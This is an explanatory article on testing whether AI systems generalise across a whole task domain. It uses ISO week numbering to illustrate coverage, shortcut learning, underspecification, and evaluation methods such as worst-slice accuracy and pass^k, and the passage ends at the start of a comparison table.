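# Testing Whether AI Systems Can Handle Every Instance of a Task

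## What does it mean to handle any instance of a task?

Some tests of artificial intelligence check whether a system can do a task in every case the task covers, not only in cases like those in its training data. For example, a system might be asked to give the week number of any date under the international standard for numbering weeks. Suppose it correctly puts 1 January 2024, 1 January 2025 and 1 January 2026 each in week 1 of its year. It then puts 1 January 2027 in week 1 of 2027, but that day falls in week 53 of 2026. Further questions show that the system places dates correctly in some weeks and wrongly in others, and its users get no warning of which weeks it will get wrong.

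There are two obvious ways to judge such a system. The first is that it is not truly general. If it had learned how weeks work, it would have placed the 2027 date by the same method as the others, so the error suggests that even its correct answers did not come from an understanding of the calendar. The second is that its developers trained it poorly, with too few examples or too lopsided a set, and that the same kind of system would place every date correctly with better training. On the first view, new examples should correct only the weeks they contain and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, while on the second, the right examples should correct the rest of the calendar as well.

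### The calendar rules

The Gregorian calendar, introduced in 1582, is the civil calendar in use today. An ordinary year has 365 days and a leap year has 366. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 1600, 2000 and 2400 are leap years, and 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 are not.

Any 400 consecutive years contain 100 multiples of four. Three of those are century years that fail the extra condition, which leaves 97 leap days. The total length is therefore

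400 × 365 + 97 = 146,097 days,

and 146,097 is 7 × 20,871. The 400-year cycle is a whole number of weeks, with nothing left over, so the weekdays repeat along with the leap years: 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2427 are both Fridays. Had a single day remained, the full pattern would take 2,800 years to come round.

Week numbers need one more rule, which the International Organization for Standardization sets out in ISO 8601-1 (ISO, 2019). A week runs from Monday to Sunday, and week 1 of a year is the week that includes the year's first Thursday. This assigns each week to the year in which most of its days fall, because the year that includes the Thursday includes at least four of the seven days. A few days around New Year can therefore belong to a week of the neighbouring year.

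Every year has either 52 or 53 Thursdays, and so either 52 or 53 weeks. The 400-year cycle has 20,871 weeks, 71 more than it would if every year had 52, so 71 of the years must have a week 53. These long years are the ones that begin on a Thursday and the leap years that begin on a Wednesday. They usually come five or six years apart, as with 2020, 2026, 2032 and 2037.

Finding the week that contains 1 January 2027, the date in the opening example, takes a few steps. 1 January 2026 was a Thursday, and 2026 has 365 days, one more than 52 full weeks, so 1 January 2027 is a Friday. Its week runs from Monday 28 December 2026 to Sunday 3 January 2027. The Thursday of that week is 31 December 2026, so the whole week belongs to 2026. The first Thursday of 2026 was 1 January, and 31 December comes 52 weeks later, which makes it the 53rd Thursday. 1 January 2027 is therefore the Friday of week 53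 of 2026. These steps aren't specific to 2027 and would also work for 1 January 2311.

### Instances, domains and coverage

In *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), the computational linguist David Schlangen treats a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs. People can specify the mapping by describing it in words or by supplying a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs. An *instance* is one case of a task, such as naming the weekday of 4 December 2026 (a Friday). A task's *domain* is all the instances its description covers.

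The wording of a task's description affects which instances count and which answers are correct. "Name the weekday of any Gregorian date from 2000 to 2399" covers exactly 146,097 dates. Without the years, it is unclear whether 1 January 1500 counts, because the Gregorian calendar only came into use in 1582. If a question asks for "the week number" without mentioning the ISO standard, an American who counts weeks from Sunday may give a different answer that is also correct.

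A dataset can be entirely accurate and still cover only part of the task it is described as representing. Schlangen gives the example of a set of giraffe pictures with correct captions, which represents the task of describing giraffe pictures rather than pictures in general. A list of correct weekdays for 2015 to 2025 has the same problem if the task is supposed to cover the whole calendar.

A system's *training distribution* consists of the kinds of instances it learned from and how often each kind occurred. An instance is *out of distribution* if it differs in kind from those. An instance can be new to the system and still be in distribution. For example, the training text may never give the weekday of 9 June 2015, but if it is full of other dates from that year, a question about that weekday is well inside the training distribution. A date in 2287 would be out of distribution for a system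 trained only on dates from the past century, as would a question about week numbers for a system trained only on days and months.

*Coverage* is the share of a domain's instances that a system handles correctly. A *rule* is a single procedure that gives the right answer for every instance, as the Thursday rule does for week numbers. A *patchwork* is a collection of memorised answers and partial procedures that gives the right answer only in parts of the domain.

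A partial procedure can appear to work well. One way to get a week number is to count the days from 1 January, divide by seven and round up. In 2024, which began on a Monday, this is right for every day except 30 and 31 December. In 2026, which began on a Thursday, it is right from Thursday to Sunday and wrong from Monday to Wednesday throughout the year. It also puts every 1 January in week 1, which is the error the system made in the opening example. Combined with some memorised facts about well-known dates, this method would satisfy a casual user for quite a while.

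Some procedures come closer still to being rules. Some software, including Lotus Notes, assumed that a year has 53 weeks only if it is an ordinary year beginning on a Thursday or a leap year beginning on a Wednesday. This gave the right answer for all 27 years from 1977 to 2003, but failed in 2004, a leap year that began on a Thursday. It is wrong for 13 of every 400 years, so its coverage of the question "does this year have a week 53?" is nearly 97 per cent.

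The same flaw can reduce a system's coverage of one task much more than its coverage of another. A system that treats every fourth year as a leap year, with no exception for century years, misclassifies only 2100, 2200 and 2300 between 2000 and 2399, so it covers more than 99 per cent of the task of identifying leap years. If the same system works out weekdays by counting forward from 1 January 2000, it is right up to 28 February 2100. It then inserts a day that does not exist, and every weekday it gives for the rest of the period is wrong, so it covers only about 25 per cent of that task.

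### Why training examples are uneven

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. In training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. The procedure repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples that show how the model should respond to requests. Training need not include any explanation of how the calendar works, and most dates in the training text are there because someone happened to write them down.

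People write about some years more than others. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The models were trained on a large collection of web text, then on a smaller curated mix, and then on fine-tuning examples. The researchers counted how often each year from 1900 to 2100 follows the word "In" at each stage. The examples clustered around different years at each stage, with 2008 the most frequent in the web text, 2010 in the curated mix and 2023 in the fine-tuning data.

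Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked the models for the current year using ten different prompts. Before fine-tuning, the answers varied with the prompt and averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model's size and stage. After fine-tuning, every prompt produced 2023. That was the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data, but it was also the last, so the result doesn't show that frequency was the cause. A result from the Japanese calendar, which counts years from the start of each imperial era, is more directly relevant to date arithmetic. In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found that one model's accuracy rose with how often an era's years occur in its training text, with a correlation of 0.9959, though over only four changes of era.

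Some instances are also rare in the domain itself. Only 71 of the 20,871 weeks in a cycle are a week 53, about one in 294. Even a training text that mentioned every week equally often would contain few of them, and real text does not mention weeks equally often. Mistakes on such weeks barely affect the measure that training improves, which is an average over all the text. A model that is right everywhere except in week 53 would score almost the same as a model that has the rule. The rare cases themselves therefore create little pressure to replace a good patchwork with a rule. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces a rule anyway.

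### Why the calendar suits such a test

Finding the weekday of a calendar date is a convenient test of whether a system uses a rule or a patchwork. The whole rule fits in a paragraph, and text about it is easy to find, so a failure can't be blamed on the task being obscure. The domain is also much larger than the set of dates people commonly write about. Its size alone doesn't rule out memorisation, since a computer could store all 146,097 answers, but memorisation is less likely because ordinary text is unlikely to give the weekday of a date in 2287.

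The answers are also easy to check. A few lines of code produce the correct answer for every date, whereas a translation or a description of a picture might need a panel of judges to agree on whether it is good enough. The awkward cases are rare, but a tester can list all of them beforehand: the three skipped leap years in each cycle, the 71 long years, and the days around New Year that belong to a neighbouring year's week. A random sample of a hundred dates would probably contain none from week 53, but a tester who knows the rule can include some deliberately.

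Few domains can be tested as completely as the calendar. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can represent an ability as vague as "language understanding", because datasets are always specific, finite and bound to a context. Their objection has little force against a test of the calendar, which repeats every 400 years, so a patient tester could ask about every date in the cycle. It is still a strong objection to treating the result as a measure of general ability.

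### Any week and any job

A system might be general within a task, in that it can place any week of the calendar. It might also be general across tasks, in that it can do any job someone gives it, such as placing a week, drafting a contract, planning a delivery route, or finding the fault in a program. Raji and colleagues draw a related distinction when they set aside the goal of artificial general intelligence and look at claims that a system has one general skill, such as vision or language, which they regard as the logically prior issue.

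The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) offers a finer scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He describes generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before. He calls it local when a system handles new cases from a known distribution within a single task or a well-defined set of tasks. It is broad when the system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen, and extreme when it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with its past experience. A system that learned from recent dates and can also place a date in 2287 has gone a little beyond local generalisation, because that date lies outside the distribution it learned from, although it is still doing one task.

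A system can handle every instance of one task and be unable to do anything else. An ordinary calendar program, for example, places all 20,871 weeks in the cycle correctly but has no other abilities. Chollet would not credit it with any generalisation, because he argues that a sorting algorithm that has been proved correct faces no uncertainty and so has nothing to generalise to. A perfect score on every week would be excellent evidence that a system can place weeks, but it would not show whether the system could also draft a contract. A gap in coverage does not prove a lack of breadth either, since a system that misplaces week 53 may still do well at hundreds of other jobs. How many such gaps are compatible with general intelligence depends on its definition, which researchers have not agreed on.

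## Why can a system score well on a test and still fail on much of the domain?

A test contains only some of a domain's instances, and several procedures may give the right answer to all of them. A system that has learned the wrong procedure can pass the test and then fail on other instances. For example, every year from 2021 to 2025 has 52 weeks in the ISO calendar, but 2026 has 53, so a system that always answers 52 would pass a test on those five years and fail on 2026.

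### Three systems and one set of examples

Suppose three systems learn to place dates in ISO weeks, using only examples from the ISO years 2021 to 2025. These years run from Monday 4 January 2021 to Sunday 28 December 2025, a total of 260 weeks, or 1,820 days. The first system memorises the week for each of the 1,820 dates. The second learns to count forward from 4 January 2021 and start a new year every 52 weeks. The third learns the Thursday rule.

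All three systems place every date in the five years correctly, so no test on those years can distinguish them, however long it is. The table has no entry for 29 December 2025, the first day of week 1 of 2026. The 52-week system makes no mistakes for another 52 weeks, then places 28 December 2026 in week 1 of 2027. Only the system with the Thursday rule correctly places that day in week 53 of 2026.

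The 52-week system stays a week ahead of the calendar until the end of 2032, the next long year, and is two weeks ahead after that. It is also wrong when it counts backwards, because 2020 had a week 53. It scored perfectly on its training years, but over a full 400-year cycle it gives the right week and year for only 312 of the 20,871 weeks, about 1.5 per cent.

More examples would help only up to a point. Adding 2020 to the training data would rule out the idea that every year has 52 weeks. But the years from 2020 to 2031 fit the idea that every sixth year has a week 53. That idea is right for 2032 but wrong for 2037, much as the Lotus Notes rule worked for 27 years and failed in the 28th.

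### What a random test guarantees

Developers commonly shuffle their examples, train a system on most of them and keep the rest as a test set. The test items are new to the system but come from the same distribution as the training items. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a system can do well on such a test if it is roughly right on the part of the domain where most of the examples fall.

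*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract about the system's average performance on future data from the same distribution. This is useful to a company whose customers will keep asking about the same kinds of dates in the same proportions. But an average doesn't show which dates the system gets wrong, and the contract no longer applies once customers ask about other years.

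A tester could instead pick 300 weeks at random from the whole 400-year cycle. Suppose the system places all of them correctly. If it fails on a share *p* of all weeks, its chance of answering *n* random questions correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5 per cent. More generally, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

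Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their patients has yet had a complication. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley (1983) and say it applies to samples of more than 30. For 300 weeks without a failure, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. One per cent of 20,871 weeks is about 209 weeks, or four years.

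The 209 is an upper limit on how many weeks the system gets wrong, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who have seen no failures should also use whatever else they know, and that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire when later calculations depend on it. A tester who has found the Thursday rule in a program's code has good reason to expect far fewer than 209 failures. A tester who knows that calendar software often goes wrong around New Year has reason to expect some failures there.

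Rare exceptions are easy for a random sample to miss. Week 53 makes up 71 of the 20,871 weeks, so the chance that 300 random weeks include none of them is

(1 − 71/20,871)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A system that fails on every week 53 and nowhere else would get a perfect score about 36 per cent of the time. The tester would need about 880 random weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one week 53.

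These figures assume that the tester samples from the whole cycle. If the 300 questions are all about 2021 to 2025, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate, but only for those five years. The 52-week system would pass that test every time and still be wrong about more than 98 per cent of the cycle.

### Grue

The problem of choosing between procedures that fit the same examples is much older than machine learning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous version of it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These emeralds seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different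 colors for any emerald first examined after *t*.

*Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a text from the University of Notre Dame, concludes that not all generalisations gain support from their instances. Goodman's example is "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before *t* and blue otherwise. He argued that a word isn't artificial just because its definition mentions a time. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, and would find "green" artificial.

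Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because it has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. Other philosophers reply that nothing we already know about emeralds suggests that their colour depends on when someone first looks at them. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on something other than the emeralds observed so far.

Simplicity alone would be a poor guide in the calendar. The correct rule makes exceptions for years that begin on certain weekdays, but to someone who has seen only 2021 to 2025, it looks as contrived as "grue", and "every year has 52 weeks" looks like the natural generalisation. The training dates do contain a clue, because the start of the ISO year moves earlier, from 4 January 2021 for the 2021 year to 30 December 2024 for the 2025 year. A learner that assumes week numbers must stay in step with the ordinary year would expect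 an extra week sooner or later, but without that assumption it would have no reason to.

### Quus

Saul Kripke raised a related problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke interprets Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work as a sceptical argument about meaning and a sceptical solution. Verheggen gives the central example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. A woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic says she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past usage.

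Every sum the woman has done fits both functions. Observing an emerald's colour after *t* would settle the dispute about grue, but Kripke's sceptic denies that any fact about her determines which function she meant. If she explained that she adds by counting the two groups together, the sceptic could reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

The most common reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and that they include tendencies to make mistakes. If dispositions fix what people mean, then a person who regularly forgets to carry is correctly computing some other function. In his sceptical solution, the community credits someone with meaning addition when their answers agree often enough with everyone else's.

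A calendar test avoids most of this trouble because the tester can check every week in the cycle against the ISO standard without deciding what the system means by "week". But Kripke's point about mistakes still applies to a system that gets some weeks wrong. If it places 28 December 2026 in week 1 of 2027, it may have made a mistake in applying the Thursday rule or correctly applied the 52-week rule.

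### Block's machine

Even a perfect score on every instance doesn't show how the system produces its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so Block supposes that a large team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible and stores the list in the machine.

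When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it repeats this until the hour is over. It always has a sensible answer, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

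The main objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample only has to be logically possible. A critic could amend the definition so that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in the number of possibilities. But Block points out that this adds a condition on the system's internal processing, which is what he was arguing for.

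Block's reply works for the concept of intelligence, but the objection still matters to anyone testing a real system. The calendar is small enough to memorise, so a system could score perfectly on week numbers by using a lookup table. A table for the number of days between any two dates in the cycle would need about 21 billion entries, and a table for conversation would be too large to build. The larger the domain, the better the evidence that a system with wide coverage is doing more than looking up answers. For a small domain, we may have to examine the system's internals to get that evidence.

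A system can be a patchwork of methods even when the domain is large. Block suggests that a more practical machine might combine a small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a 1960s program that picked out key words and turned them into questions. He thinks this machine might do as well as most people, because people misread sentences and get bored.

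A system's purpose determines whether it matters how the system gets its answers. Chollet considers task performance a perfectly good measure of success if people only want the system to do that task as specified. For example, an office that only needs week numbers can use a complete table. But he considers task performance a poor measure if the system has to cope with situations its makers did not plan for.

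### Shortcut learning

Neural networks, which include language models, can also learn an unintended procedure that happens to fit their training examples. Geirhos and colleagues use the term *shortcuts* for such procedures, which work on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its performance fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' position instead of their shape.

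The network could have passed the original test in at least three ways: by using the shapes, the positions or, because the moons were smaller than the stars, the number of white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test with the same arrangement can distinguish between these procedures, just as no question about 2021 to 2025 can distinguish between the three calendar systems. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns at every position in a picture, could not have used the positions.

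This also happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. Chollet reports a similar problem on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

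A larger dataset would help if it included X-rays from enough different hospitals, but Geirhos and colleagues found that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), a later paper on image classifiers, says that networks tend to learn the easier features whenever these are enough to classify the training pictures correctly. It also discusses "unlearnable examples", which are pictures with specially designed noise added. Networks trained on them do very badly on ordinary test pictures, and researchers suspect this is because the networks learn the easy pattern in the noise instead of the objects.

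### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so the examples don't fully explain such failures. They call a training process *underspecified* when it could produce many different systems that do equally well on a test drawn from the training distribution. Which one it produces may then depend on arbitrary details.

They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. Yet in the model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent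 of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5 per cent.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the network's initial settings. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

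The random seed explains only part of this failure, because all 50 copies did far worse on the pixelated pictures. A larger model trained on many more images did considerably better, averaging 55.5 per cent on the pixelated pictures. The scores of its 30 copies still varied about eight times as much on these pictures as on the ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found a wider spread in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are, varying only the random seeds. The versions performed almost equally on the usual measure, with scores that correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

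These results show why testing one trained system may not be enough to judge the method that produced it. If one system misplaces week 53, another trained on the same dates with a different seed might place it correctly, and a tester would have to train several to find out. BERT is tiny by current standards, though, and these results don't show how much today's language models vary.

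## How is a test built to cover a whole domain?

Testers usually can't ask about every instance, so they have to choose which ones to include. They can choose in several ways, each of which catches some kinds of failure and misses others.

### Random generation from a template

A template is a question with a blank in it, such as "Which ISO week contains ___?" A program fills the blank at random and works out the correct answer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such programs. One generates calendar questions, such as what weekday a date falls on or whether a year is a leap year. The programs have separate settings for difficulty and style, so a tester can reword a question without making it harder.

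Random questions from the whole 400-year cycle would expose a system that had only memorised recent dates. They are less useful for finding rare exceptions, because even a sample of several hundred weeks may not include a week 53.

A template can also leave out part of the domain by accident. A programmer who needs random dates might pick a day from 1 to 28 to avoid impossible dates such as 30 February. The test would then never include 30 or 31 December, the only days in 2024 on which dividing the day count by seven gives the wrong week. A system using that method would get full marks on 2024 dates.

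*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a way to check for such omissions. Moffitt's program generates new instances of 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how to turn the first grid of a pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid has three pink rectangles on a cyan background, some with holes. In the second grid, each rectangle has a green border and the holes are yellow.

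People made the original examples by hand, typically three to five for each puzzle. To make a new example of the rectangle puzzle, ARC-GEN picks random sizes and positions, tries again if the rectangles overlap, and cuts holes in some of them. It then draws both grids together. Moffitt found that writing such a program is usually easier than writing one that solves the puzzle, because the generator has all the details of the answer from the start.

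To check that ARC-GEN can produce every original example, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that reproduce each one. People could still disagree about which other grids belong to the same puzzle.

The range of examples a generator produces can greatly affect which programs pass. Moffitt tested 108 puzzle-solving programs from an earlier project, BARC, and all of them solved the examples from ARC-GEN, which stay close to the puzzles as people first drew them. Only 4 solved the examples from RE-ARC, another generator, which varies things the original puzzles kept fixed, such as the size of the grid.

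### Held-out regions

A developer can keep a whole part of the domain out of the training data and then test the system on it. Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in 2018 with computer-generated puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. According to the World Economic Forum's *DeepMind created an IQ test for AI*, the systems answered about 75 per cent of the puzzles correctly when the training and test puzzles used the same factors, such as the number of shapes in each picture.

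The systems did much worse when the factors differed, for example when they had learned from puzzles about the number of shapes and were then tested on puzzles about the shapes' positions. They struggled even when going from dark objects to light ones. A test on randomly chosen puzzles of the familiar kind would have produced only the 75 per cent figure.

For the calendar, a developer could train a system on dates from 2000 to 2199 and from 2300 to 2399, then test it on the 2200s. This would be fair because the training dates include two century years without a leap day, 2100 and 2300, and one with a leap day, 2000. Training only on 2000 to 2099 and testing on the 2100s would be much less fair. Those training dates don't show that 2100 is not a leap year, so a failure might be due more to the examples than to the system.

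The main drawback is that the tester has to control the training data. Outsiders can't remove the 2200s from the data a commercial language model was trained on. They can test it on years that people seldom write about, but they can't be sure those years were absent from that data.

### Boundary cases

Software testers have long divided a program's possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tested each group and the boundaries between them. Calendar years, for example, fall into 14 groups, because a year can begin on any of seven weekdays and can be ordinary or leap. The boundaries include the end of February and the days around New Year.

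Testing the combinations is important too. The Lotus Notes rule for long years failed only on leap years that begin on a Thursday, so a tester who tried one leap year and one year beginning on a Thursday could easily have missed the error. Trying one year from each of the 14 groups would have found it.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the same idea to language. They wrote sets of very simple sentences, each set testing one ability, and gave them to commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. One program failed on 76.4 per cent of simple negated sentences such as "I didn't love the food." The researchers also gave their method to a team responsible for such a commercial program, and the team found new bugs despite having already tested it extensively.

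Boundary cases are limited because someone has to think of them. A tester who knows the calendar rules can list the awkward dates, but a language model may fail for reasons unrelated to those rules, such as a mistake about one particular date that was repeated often in its training text.

### Variant families

A variant family is a set of questions that need the same solution but differ in details such as wording. "Which ISO week contains 1 January 2027?" could become "My contract starts on the first of January 2027. Which ISO week is that?" If the system gets only one of these right, its answer depends on a detail that shouldn't matter.

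Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a tester can check for this without an answer key, because the answers only have to agree. They swapped the place names in tweets about airlines, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet is a complaint, and one commercial program's answer changed for 20.8 per cent of the tweets. Calendar questions allow similar checks, because two dates exactly 400 years or one week apart must fall on the same weekday.

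Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score a system by dividing its accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, and cap the result at 1. They do the same for changes in the system's surroundings, such as a different date format.

Answers can agree and still be wrong. A system that wrongly puts 1 January 2027 in week 1 however the question is worded would pass a test of agreement, so the tester still needs to know some of the right answers.

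### Changed rules

A tester can also change the rules and see whether the system's answers change with them. Suppose a week has eight days, numbered 1 to 8, and 1 January 2026 is day 1. Then 1 January 2027 is day 6, because 365 = 45 × 8 + 5. A system that relies on the fact that a date usually moves forward one weekday each year would answer day 2.

Results are easier to interpret when the tester makes only a small change to a question. For example, 1 March 2100 will be a Monday, but if the tester says "Suppose that 2100 were a leap year", the right answer becomes Tuesday. A system that gets both answers right is unlikely to have looked both up, because hardly anyone has written down the second one.

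Failure is harder to interpret, because someone who has used seven-day weeks all their life might make mistakes with eight-day weeks despite understanding both. A system could likewise have a sound rule for the real calendar but be unable to adapt it. Success also doesn't show that a system can handle every real date, because it could do well with eight-day weeks and still treat 2100 as a leap year.

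### Automated search

In an automated search, a program uses the system's earlier answers to choose the next question. For example, the system that counts forward from 1 January 2000 and treats every fourth year as a leap year gives the right weekday for 1 January 2000 and the wrong one for 31 December 2399. The program asks about a date halfway between them, then repeats this on the later half if the answer is right or the earlier half if it is wrong. It needs at most 18 questions to find that the errors begin on 1 March 2100.

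The method works this well only because the system is right up to a certain date and wrong after it. If the errors are scattered, the program can start from a known failure and ask about similar dates, such as the same day in other years that begin on the same weekday. If the system sometimes answers the same question differently, the program should repeat each question before choosing the next date to test.

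A search is useful for finding failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are because it deliberately targets cases where failures are likely. The same caution applies to any test that selects its questions for difficulty. For example, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) built its test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

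### Mean accuracy and the worst slice

The simplest score is mean accuracy, the share of all attempts that are correct. It can be high even when a system fails completely on a small part of the domain. For example, a system that is wrong on every week 53 and right everywhere else has a mean accuracy of 99.66 per cent.

To avoid this, a tester can divide the domain into slices and report the accuracy on the worst one:

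worst-slice accuracy = min(*A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₘ),

where *A*₁ is the accuracy on slice 1 and so on. The system that fails on week 53 scores zero if week 53 is a slice of its own. If the tester slices the calendar by century instead, it scores more than 99 per cent on every slice.

A system's performance can vary widely between slices of a domain. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a hotel booking. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5 per cent, but scored 80.7 per cent on retail tasks and 50.0 per cent on travel bookings. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.6 per cent on retail and only 8.3 per cent on car insurance.

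But the worst slice can look bad by chance. Suppose a system is 97 per cent accurate on each of ten slices, and the tester asks 30 questions from each. There is a 92 per cent chance that the system will make two or more errors on at least one slice, and so score 93 per cent or less on it. The tester should retest the worst slice with new questions before concluding that the system is less accurate there.

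### pass@k and pass^k

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Two scores summarise repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* are right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

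pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

If a system has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that four attempts all succeed is 88.5 per cent (0.97⁴), and the chance that sixteen all succeed is 61 per cent (0.97¹⁶). The chance that at least one of four succeeds is more than 99.999 per cent.

The appropriate score depends on what happens to the wrong answers. A programmer can run several candidate programs through automatic checks and keep one that works, so pass@k makes sense there. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where people need the system to get it right every time. Pass^k also makes sense when someone asks for a week number and can't check the answer.

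To estimate these scores, a tester makes *n* attempts at each question and counts the number of successes, *c*. Yao and colleagues use the formulas

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The tester then averages over all the questions.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting *c*/*n* into the simpler formula instead makes pass@k too low on average. With two successes in eight attempts and *k* = 4, for example, the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68 per cent, while the better one gives 1 − 15/70 = 79 per cent. The same shortcut makes pass^k too high on average.

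### Why real errors are not independent

The 88.5 per cent figure is based on the unrealistic assumption that every attempt at every question has the same 97 per cent chance of success. If a system puts 28 December 2026 in the wrong week because it treats every year as having 52 weeks, it will probably make the same mistake next time.

At the other extreme, a system might always be right on 97 per cent of the questions and always wrong on the other 3 per cent. Then pass^4, pass^16 and pass@16 are all 97 per cent. Most systems are somewhere in between. Pass^k is the average of *p*ᵏ over the questions, which is never lower than the average *p* raised to the power *k*. When some questions are harder than others, pass^k is therefore higher than the independent calculation gives, and pass@k is lower.

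The difference can be very large. The table compares results on Yao and colleagues' retail tasks and Li and colleagues' office tasks with the results we would expect if errors were independent.

| System | Source | One attempt | All *k* attempts | All *k*, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
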